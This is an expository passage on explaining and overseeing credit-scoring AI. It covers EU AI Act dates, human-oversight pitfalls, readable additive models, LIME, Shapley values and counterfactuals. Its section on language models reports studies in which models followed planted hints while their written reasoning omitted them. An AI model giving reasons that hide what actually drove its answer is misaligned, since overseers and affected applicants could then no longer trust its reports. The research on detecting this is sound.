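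*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026 for Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review notes that the listed uses include credit assessment, employment and education.

Article 86 has no special date in the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the provision that classes the listed uses as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. If an applicant invoked Article 86 today, her bank might reply that no credit scoring system yet counts as high-risk. That would be a reasonable argument, but the bank would be unwise to base its procedures on it.

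The Act also exempts high-risk systems that providers put on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that the exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. A bank that buys an established scoring product in 2028 may therefore find that Article 13 never applied to its vendor, so it should ask in the contract for the information that Article 13 requires.

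### What human review needs in order to work

A bank can give its officers the right to overrule a model and still have no effective oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, examines why in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The report's list of twelve mistaken assumptions could serve as a checklist for anyone preparing to comply with Article 14, though it offers no legal interpretation.

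Two of the assumptions are about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Another seven are about how people and systems work together:

- automation does not influence human judgment;
- a decision is not automated if a human supervises it;
- the operator has the authority to decide;
- a person and a machine together do better than either alone;
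- the operator has adequate means of overriding the system;
- transparency and explainable AI improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The remaining three are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training or guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff passed many automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

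The assumption about explainable AI is the one most relevant to what a bank should buy. The EDPS argues that explanations tend to clarify a system's routine behaviour but may not reveal when it has met a case it cannot handle, which is when oversight matters most. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model look sound. The EDPS therefore objects to relying on explanations as the means of oversight, but it still calls for systems to give a clear rationale for their outputs and for deployers to give people explanations that let them challenge decisions.

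The report lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues: the operator needs a means of intervening, relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit her role. Explanations can help with the information but do little about the other three. The report also describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and lending professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. If the loan officers behave the same way, telling them that a score depends on an applicant's postcode won't ensure that they correct the score.

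### Explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it

One remedy for weak oversight is to involve the officer before the model has finished running. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that this makes it easier to explain a decision but harder to say who was responsible for it.

They model the arrangement as an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as real only if her answer can affect the possible outputs in some way other than stopping the program. In "trivial monitoring" there are no real questions, so she can only let the program finish or stop it. In "endpoint action" there is one real question, at the end, and her answer is the output. In "involved interaction" there are several.

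A loan officer who sees a score and then chooses whether to lend is taking an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the program might prompt her to say whether the applicant had a good reason for paying late, recalculate, and then prompt her to say whether the new job is permanent. She learns something from each question about what the program is doing at that point, so one large opaque process becomes several smaller ones. But if the borrower later defaults, it may be hard to tell which answer or calculation led to the mistake, whereas the officer's contribution is much clearer when she makes a single decision at the end.

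Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. Their formal definitions distinguish the arrangements, but their argument for the trade-off is informal. A bank could reduce the problem by recording each answer and rerunning the program with one answer changed. This would not always be enough, because a different answer might have led to different questions, and nobody knows how the officer would have answered those.

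Responsibility can also be assigned when nobody knows which step caused a mistake. Under the GDPR, the controller, which is the organisation that decides how and why personal data are used, must show that it complied. Chiodo and colleagues themselves point to British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. The courts divided liability among the employers according to exposure, although nobody could show which one had caused the disease.

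Clear attribution of responsibility can also be unfair. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver was held criminally liable. She had been looking away from the road, but the system gave her its first warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. A bank that gives its officers the final decision should therefore check that they have the time, information and authority to prevent the mistakes it will hold them responsible for.

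### Which duties concern the model and which concern the decision

| Duty | Who benefits | What the duty requires | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to an automated decision | An intelligible account of how the system used her data to reach the result | The decision, including the model's part in it |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The same person | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Review of the decision |
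| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Information for interpreting outputs and using the system properly | The model's behaviour, performance and limits |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer | The ability to understand the system's limits, interpret outputs and overrule them | The model's limits and each output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The decision |
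| Regulation B | A credit applicant | Specific principal reasons for the refusal | The decision |

None of these duties requires a bank to explain its whole model to an applicant. The general information about the model goes mainly to the people who use and oversee it, and much of it is credibility evidence. Applicants are entitled to an explanation of the decision that they can understand and that is true of the model the bank used. With an opaque model, identifying the principal reasons among several hundred interacting inputs is much harder than testing a few changes. A bank that cannot identify those reasons reliably has a legal reason to choose a simpler model.

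## Choosing between a readable model, an added explanation and a model's own reasons

A bank that wants true reasons for its scores has three options. It can use a readable model, whose calculation a person can follow from start to finish. It can keep an opaque model and run another method afterwards to explain each output. Or it can use a large language model and have it write out its reasons.

To compare the options, suppose the risk of default is 10% for applicants with neither high debt nor missed payments, 30% with high debt only, 20% with missed payments only, and 60% with both. Each factor adds more risk when the other is present. High debt alone adds 20 percentage points and missed payments alone add 10, but together they add 50. As before, the bank refuses anyone above 25%.

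### Models made of separate curves

A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up a separate contribution from each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability, the x's are the inputs, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that turns one input into points. The function g puts probabilities on a scale where points can be added, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The toy credit model from earlier is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line.

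A curve can represent more than a straight line can. For example, it can show the uneven effect of late payments in the bank's large model, with values of 0 for no late payments, 0.1 for one and 0.6 for two. An officer can read these values off a graph.

One-input curves still cannot represent factors that strengthen each other's effects. In log odds, an applicant with neither high debt nor missed payments starts at −2.20. High debt alone adds 1.35 and missed payments alone add 0.81, so a GAM that fits those cases gives an applicant with both a total of −0.04, or 49% instead of 60%. The GA²M extends the GAM with terms for selected pairs of inputs. A pair term of 0.44 for having both factors raises the prediction to 60%, and a person can inspect such a term as a small table or heat map.

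To explain an applicant's score, the bank lists each factor's contribution to it, largest first. The list is faithful because it is the calculation itself, so it is a sound basis for the principal reasons that Regulation B requires.

### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

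Asthmatic patients in the data really did die less often than other patients, because they received effective intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home, even though their lower death rate depended on that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma input. But they worried because they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care and so looked safer than they were. The project therefore went ahead with logistic regression, though on one dataset its AUC was 0.77, against 0.86 for the neural networks. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

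Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a GA²M on the project's other dataset, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had 56 terms, one for each input and ten for pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern was again present and visible on its own graph. The model also showed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed and which probably had the same cause.

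*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers believe the 1990s neural network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time, because the rule-based system had no rules about either. A readable model trained alongside an opaque one may therefore reveal only some of the opaque model's faults.

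An expert can edit a GA²M by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so removing one does not change the average score. Deleting the asthma input and retraining would be less safe, because the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease could then include part of the same effect.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the fault. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so scoring them as low risk improved the model's measured accuracy, and correcting the fault could have lowered its AUC. This seriously limits credibility evidence, because a record of past cases can mislead when the new system would change how people act on such cases. A bank would have the same problem if it had lent to former bankrupts only after a long interview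 and now planned to approve them on a score alone. The low default rate among those it interviewed would be weak evidence of how often those approved by score would default.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired pneumonia model suits a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients given the care they normally get. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs the repaired model.

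A person can read a curve without being able to explain it. The risk of dying jumped at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess at the reasons, such as retirement for the first jump and less aggressive treatment for the second. The heart-rate curve was flat across the normal range because nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered those rates as zero.

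Size also limits readability. The same researchers built a second GA²M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read with care, so they looked at the terms that contributed most to individual patients' predictions. One patient with a 93% predicted risk had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year, which a doctor can easily check against the file. But a bad curve among the thousands might go unnoticed until it had a large effect on a patient's predicted risk.

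### Whether a readable model is less accurate

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She argues that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on properly prepared tables of meaningful inputs.

Readability can even raise accuracy, because it helps people find mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. By reading the models, the team could correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

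Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It also requires fewer entries, which makes clerical mistakes less likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

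COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity than it may seem, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows mainly that the courts gained nothing from secrecy. Her report that standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest no better than readable ones is more relevant to complexity.

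The medical results also support her. On the pneumonia data, the GA²M had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, two kinds of opaque model that combine many decision trees. On readmissions, the GA²M and the boosted trees had nearly equal AUCs, 0.7833 and 0.7835. For credit, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports that some leading scholars expect no advantage from black boxes on the tabular data that lenders mostly use. This is expert opinion, so a bank should still compare the two kinds of model on its own data.

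There is also evidence that choosing a readable model can reduce accuracy. The 1990s project lost 0.09 of AUC on one dataset by choosing logistic regression. A GA²M might have closed that gap, but Caruana and colleagues tested theirs on another dataset, where the gap had been only about 0.02. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* repeats the claim that black boxes' superiority is a myth, but acknowledges that with ample data they are more expressive than traditional linear models and take less effort to build.

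*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* goes further and argues that readable models cannot adequately handle many interesting real-world problems. It also cites Watson and colleagues, who, like London, put results for patients ahead of explanation. The limits of readable models are clearest with images and free text, because a curve for a single pixel would mean nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can build some readable structure into such models without losing accuracy.

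Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Under the version of the rule in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the deployer would have to prove that no such model exists. That is nearly impossible, because failing to find one may only mean that nobody tried very hard. Her weaker proposal, which is more practical, would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A buyer can put this requirement in a contract without waiting for a law, and should ask who built the interpretable model and how much work went into it.

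### Fitting a simple model around one case

Suppose the bank keeps an opaque model, which produced the four default risks above. An officer wants to know why an applicant with high debt and missed payments has a score of 60%.

One widely used method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a simple model that people can interpret (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

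1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file.
2. It runs the opaque model on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives copies that closely resemble the real file more weight.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results and reports the weights in that formula as the explanation.

Only four files are possible in the example. If the real file has full weight, each file with one factor removed has half weight, and the file with both removed has a quarter weight, the best-fitting formula assigns 33 points to high debt and 23 to missed payments. If the file with both factors removed has almost no weight, the figures approach 40 and 30. If all four files have equal weight, the figures are 30 and 20.

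The opaque model is the same in each case, and only the size of the neighbourhood changes. The officer's screen probably won't show which size the software used. The formula's scores are also slightly wrong in all but the narrowest neighbourhood, because a weighted sum cannot represent how two factors make each other worse.

### Sharing out a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who produced it together. In an explanation, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's score and a baseline. The software adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one raises or lowers the score, and averages these changes over every possible order.

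| Order | High debt adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Missed payments first | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

The shares add up to 50 points, the difference between 10% and 60%. The method's main attraction is that nothing is left over or counted twice.

But the officer cannot tell from the shares how much the risk would fall if a factor were removed. Without the high debt, the applicant's risk would be 20%, a fall of 40 points rather than the 30 in the debt's share. The two factors together add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. The Shapley calculation gives half of those points to each factor, but removing the debt removes all 20.

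An officer who took the share literally would subtract 30 from 60, get 30%, and tell the applicant that clearing her debt would not get her the loan. In fact, clearing it would bring her score below the 25% limit, and the bank would lend.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the bank compares this applicant with someone who also missed payments but has little debt, the difference is 40 points, and the software attributes all of it to high debt. With more inputs, the software also needs a rule for leaving one out. A common solution is to fill the gap with values from other applicants, but this can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so the software normally estimates each input's share from a sample of them.

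### Finding a change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different decision. The software searches for one by altering the file and rerunning the model. Here, removing the missed payments gives 30%, which is still a refusal, but removing the high debt gives 20%, which is low enough for approval. The applicant therefore learns that the bank would have lent to her if her debt had been low. This is close to what the CJEU suggested a refused customer might need to know.

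*Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes earlier work by Barbella and colleagues on support vector machines, which classify cases by drawing a boundary between two groups. They estimated how much a refused applicant's details would have to change for her to reach the boundary, and which past cases near it most influenced her result.

A counterfactual is true of the model if the bank has run the altered file through it, but it is incomplete. The applicant's counterfactual omits her missed payments, although they account for 30 points of her risk. When a model has hundreds of inputs, many changes would reverse a refusal, and the software chooses among them by some measure of how small each change is. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person. Paying off 1,000 dollars may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

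A counterfactual also does not help the officer adjust the score for a new job that is not in the file, and it does not guarantee approval to an applicant who pays off the debt. If she empties her savings to do so, she changes two inputs, and the bank may have replaced the model by the time she applies again.

### When the methods disagree

For the same applicant and the same model, a very narrow LIME fit attributes 40 points to high debt, a wider fit attributes 33, and Shapley values attribute 30, while the counterfactual includes only the debt. These results are all calculated correctly, but they answer different questions, and an officer who sees one list of reasons can easily mistake it for an answer to all of those questions.

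Real models have many more inputs, so explanation methods can also give different results about which ones matter at all. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that leading methods often gave conflicting explanations, and that practitioners resorted to ad hoc rules to choose between them. A vendor could abuse this by running several methods and showing customers whichever list of inputs looks most respectable.

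Rudin raises a more basic objection to added explanations. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, the bank could use the explanation instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, nobody knows which ones. This is a strong argument against a simplified copy of the whole model, but it doesn't apply to a statement such as "without the high debt, the score would be 20%", which can be perfectly accurate even though it couldn't replace the model.

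An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using different factors from the model itself. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a formula containing race could reproduce scores that never used it. In lending, a fitted summary might similarly attribute a refusal to an applicant's postcode when the model used only her income.

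The remedy is to test explanations against the model. Sun describes two common tests for explanations that highlight parts of an input. One removes the highlighted parts to see whether the model's confidence falls, and the other keeps only those parts to see whether the output stays the same. Both can mislead if the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Sun also found that highlights that scored well on faithfulness did not necessarily show whether a language model had used the text it received. A bank should therefore test Shapley shares as it would its simplified summary, by rerunning the model on files altered to match the officers' questions.

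### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences. Some give an answer and then justify it. Others first write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and developers have trained reasoning models to do this at length. A justification written after the answer cannot have produced it, while steps written before the answer may have, though the order alone doesn't prove that they did.

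A model's written reasons can be wrong even when its answer is right. Barot describes a study in which Jin and colleagues (2024) gave a model clinical cases with medical images and had it describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, reason through the case and choose a diagnosis from a list. The model often chose correctly, sometimes more often than physicians, but it had great difficulty with the images and so gave flawed reasoning for some correct diagnoses. Barot warns that a doctor who noticed the flaw might reject the right diagnosis. A doctor who couldn't see the image might accept a false description of it.

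A hospital that tested only the diagnoses would have missed the problem, so it has to check the reasons separately. Checking that the reasons are medically correct doesn't show that they are faithful, because a model can state a sound argument that had no influence on its answer, or a mistaken one that led to the diagnosis.

The usual test of faithfulness is to plant an influence and see whether the stated reasons mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced, and another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

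Young collected 10,276 answers that were influenced by a hint, and in about 70% of them the model acknowledged the hint in its reasons. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. The rate also varied widely by kind of hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79% of the time, a professor's opinion 54% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 36% of the time.

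This is a problem for a bank, because credit files are full of earlier decisions and colleagues' opinions. If a language model refuses an applicant partly because another officer refused her last year, its stated reasons may well include only her debts.

The percentages are not very reliable. A different automatic procedure, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 83% for the same answers. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68% and 99%. Young also reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while his own test found 75%. He suggests that the rates differ because his hints were more explicit and his criteria broader, and that the model may have been updated. A vendor's faithfulness score therefore means little unless the vendor also discloses the hints and judging rules it used.

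Reasoning models often produce a long working text and then a short answer for the user. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An officer who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that is visible in the working text. But the working texts are typically between about 800 and 3,800 tokens (word fragments) long, so few officers would have time to read them for every file.

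### What planted hints can and cannot reveal

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint isn't always unfaithful. Sun cites work by Zaman and Srivastava (2026) suggesting that it may be incomplete because the model had a limited budget for writing it. Omitting a decisive influence still matters to the reader.

Planted hints are also artificial, so researchers have looked for similar faults in ordinary answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines answers that contain a plainly illogical step and don't acknowledge it. The researchers had models grade their own steps in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as illogical in all 13 of its answers where people had confirmed such an error, and the paper concludes that the strongest models are aware of making these errors. But Claude also marked a step as illogical in 40 of its other 56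 answers, which makes its perfect score on the 13 much less impressive. Asking a model to check its own reasons could overwhelm an officer with false alarms.

Other researchers study the model's internal activity. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read this activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a language model that had read the entire chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes related work in which models settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning text.

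These results don't prove that the text has no effect, since one can often predict an outcome before the process that causes it has finished. But they suggest that there are other ways to detect a hidden influence than reading the text, and that some may be better. A probe, though, requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model from a vendor will normally lack.

Developers could try to train models to be more faithful, but the improvement may be limited to the tests they train for. When Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on particular faithfulness tests, the gains did not consistently carry over to other faithfulness tests, so the tests appear to measure different properties.

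A chain of thought that does not mirror the model's computation can still help find problems, and Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it may be highly informative for monitoring. The bank has good reason to investigate if the chain of thought mentions an applicant's postcode. Even without such a mention, the bank still has to change the postcode and rerun the file to see whether the decision changes.

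### Answers written so that people can check them

A person does not always need to know how a model reached an answer. If every step of a mathematical solution follows from the one before, the solution is correct, even if the model found it in a different way. Developers can therefore aim for reasons that people can check, without requiring them to be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

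Fluent writing makes a language model's errors harder to notice. Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, point out that people readily spot nonsense on subjects they know but tend to overlook it on subjects they don't. Readers would therefore need to know the answer already to catch these errors reliably.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions to school mathematics problems harder for people to check. In an early attempt to deal with this, they trained a small model to judge solutions and a larger one to write them. In one role, the larger model earned rewards for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in the other, for wrong solutions that it accepted, so the small model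 had to learn to catch persuasive mistakes. This training made solutions easier to check for people with limited time, with some loss of accuracy.

Another approach is to have the language model translate a question into a short computer program and let the program compute the answer. Young describes such a method by Lyu and colleagues. The program is a faithful account of the calculation because running it produces the answer, but the model may still translate the question incorrectly. The method works only for questions that can be stated formally.

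A bank could use a language model to read an applicant's payslips and statements, record each figure with the page it came from, and pass the figures to a program that calculates her income and debts. A loan officer could check every number. But the officer couldn't get from those numbers to a 32% chance of default through checkable steps, because that estimate depends on how past borrowers behaved. To judge it, the officer needs a readable model or a good record of past predictions.

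### What each option shows and hides

For a credit score based on a table of inputs, a bank should try an additive model first and choose a less readable one only if it has measured a gain in accuracy. If the bank keeps an opaque model, counterfactuals are the most useful explanation to add for refused applicants, because the bank can confirm each one by running the model. Language models are better suited to handling the documents behind the score than to calculating it.

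| Option | What it shows | What it hides | How someone would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable additive model | How much each input contributed to each score | Why a pattern exists and whether it is causal; bad curves among thousands of terms | An expert finds a curve that contradicts what she knows, as with asthma |
| LIME | Roughly how the score depends on the inputs near this case | Factors that make each other worse; the choice of neighbourhood | The weights shift when the neighbourhood changes, or reruns of altered files contradict them |
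| Shapley values | A complete division of the difference from a baseline | What would happen if one factor changed | Removing a factor and rerunning the model gives a different change from the share |
| Counterfactual | A change that would alter the decision | The other inputs, and other changes that would work | A rerun with the stated change gives the same decision, or an applicant makes the change and the bank refuses her again |
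| Written reasons | The facts and arguments in the text | Influences that the text leaves out | A planted hint changes the answer but not the reasons, or a stated fact is not in the file |
| Checkable solution | Steps that a person or program can verify | How the model found the solution | A checker finds a step that does not follow, or an expert finds errors in a sample that checkers had passed |

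## Gathering evidence that a system deserves trust

An officer who uses an opaque score has to rely on evidence about the model behind it. The bank must collect that evidence and make sure that the officer's trust is based on it rather than on a well-designed screen or the vendor's reputation.

### What makes trust warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) starts from a common definition in sociology. One person trusts another if she believes that he will act in her best interest and she accepts being vulnerable to his actions. She trusts him in order to anticipate his behaviour when she can't be certain of it.

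A person can trust a model only if relying on it could harm her and she knows this. A loan officer risks granting a loan that ends in default. An applicant, if she has any choice about the model, risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. If the officer has already decided from the applicant's file, she isn't relying on the model's score, so her agreement with it doesn't show trust. Her approval of a sales demonstration that uses old files doesn't show trust either, because she already knows how those loans turned out.

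People trust a model to do something in particular. Jacovi and Miller call this a contract and want developers to make it explicit. "The score is accurate" is too vague to test, but a bank could test whether, among applicants for personal loans under 20,000 euros, the share who default within two years is within three percentage points of the share predicted by the score. The contract should specify the context, here the type and size of loan, because a model may do well on cases like those in its training data and badly on others. Treating groups fairly and protecting applicants' data are separate contracts that need their own evidence.

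Jacovi and Miller also imagine a credit model that does no better than chance overall but is right more often about some groups than others. Suppose its predictions about default are correct for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones. If the bank has equal numbers of both, the model is right half the time. A loan officer who doesn't know the pattern gains nothing from its advice, but one who does can follow it for salaried applicants and do the opposite for self-employed ones. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means knowing which of its outputs are likely to be right, and the officer can't learn that from its average accuracy.

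A model is trustworthy if it can keep its contract, and trust in it is warranted if its trustworthiness causes the trust. A rich vendor can afford both a good model and an attractive interface, so the two often go together. But a bank officer who trusts a model because of its interface would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. Distrust is likewise warranted if the model's untrustworthiness causes it, and a bank should want its officers to distrust a model on the applicants it gets wrong.

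Other researchers define the goal differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, though researchers often link it to a match between how well people think a system performs and how well it does. An officer's trust could match a model's performance by luck if she trusts the model because she likes the screen. The causal definition excludes such cases, so it suits a bank that may replace the model and keep the screen better.

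### Trust from reasoning and trust from behaviour

Jacovi and Miller identify two ways for a model's trustworthiness to cause trust. The first, intrinsic trust, requires that the user understand how the model actually reaches its outputs and that this process match her idea of good reasoning for the task. The officer can gain intrinsic trust in the toy formula from earlier because she can follow it and agrees that late payments should raise the risk. A layperson gains none from a small decision tree for a specialist task, even if it is easy to read, because she doesn't know what good reasoning about the task looks like.

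Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. For a model, this is "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme", and the evidence can come from experts, from use or from test sets. An expert's approval helps only if the user has reason to trust the expert. Records from actual use are realistic, but a bank can't choose which loan applicants it gets, and it may never learn some of the outcomes. A test set can target one contract, such as equal performance for applicants of different races, but its cases may not resemble real applicants.

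Ferrario and Loi would accept only evidence from a system's behaviour. The pneumonia model is a reason to use evidence from inspecting the model as well, since experts could catch its fault about asthma only by reading it. Experts can't read a fully opaque model, so it needs better tests.

### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

The causal definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how trustworthy it is, and measure their trust again. They can make the model worse, make it better, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The more people's trust changes with the model's quality, the more of that trust was warranted.

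A bank could test its loan officers' trust in a model by also giving them a deliberately weakened version, using closed files so that no applicant can lose a loan. If the officers trust both versions equally, something other than the model's quality is causing their trust. Technical training may not prevent this, since Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust. Jacovi and Miller also think that methods for detecting unwarranted trust are underdeveloped.

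An officer who trusts the score because she has read a careful test report won't discover in an afternoon that someone has secretly handicapped the model. If the experiment is taken literally, her trust would count as unwarranted, although it has a better basis than most. The bank should therefore handicap the model, repeat its usual tests, give officers the new report and see whether their trust falls.

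A bank can't assume that a report on a system's reliability will change what its officers do. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 experiment with an aid for identifying combatants, by contrast, people who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than people who didn't.

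### Justified belief without transparency

Some philosophers argue that evidence of reliability is enough to justify believing a model's output. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain that process. Most people can't explain how vision works, but they are still justified in believing what they see. Durán and Formanek (2018) extended this view to computer simulations, which often involve far more steps than anyone could check. They called this computational reliabilism, and Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied it to medical AI.

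Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a computational process is reliable:

- verification and validation, meaning checks that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results agree with the world;
- robustness analysis, which examines whether results survive changes in the model or its assumptions;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge of how to build and assess such systems.

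A bank can gather evidence that an opaque credit model deserves trust without tracing how one applicant got a score of 0.32. It can test the code on files with known answers, compare scores with later defaults, check that rounding incomes to the nearest 100 euros hardly changes a score, look up how the method has performed at other lenders, and have a specialist review the work.

One objection is that test cases may not represent actual use. Jacovi and Miller set out three conditions: the test data must be correct and representative, the world must not have changed much since someone collected them, and the measure of success must capture what the contract specifies. The test data for the eye-disease model in Thailand were not representative. A reliabilist can fairly reply that the model was not reliable in that hospital, but this means that no one can carry a justification from one setting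 to another without checking.

The objection that we can learn little about one case from an average is harder to answer. For example, a self-employed 24-year-old's score comes from the model as applied to everyone, to self-employed people, and to self-employed people under 25. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and reliabilism doesn't determine which rate justifies the officer's belief. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

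The narrowest group contains too few cases to give a reliable estimate. If 20% of 140 applicants default, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Dividing the 140 by three yes-or-no characteristics leaves an average of 17 or 18 people per group and raises the margin to about 19 points. A record can therefore describe only people who are roughly similar to this applicant.

Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors need justified belief in a result before acting on it. They also hold that doctors still have to deliberate about what to do, because reliability doesn't settle everything.

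### A procedure for matching evidence to risk

Computational reliabilism describes which evidence counts but not how much of it a particular model needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to decide in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce data about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

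1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
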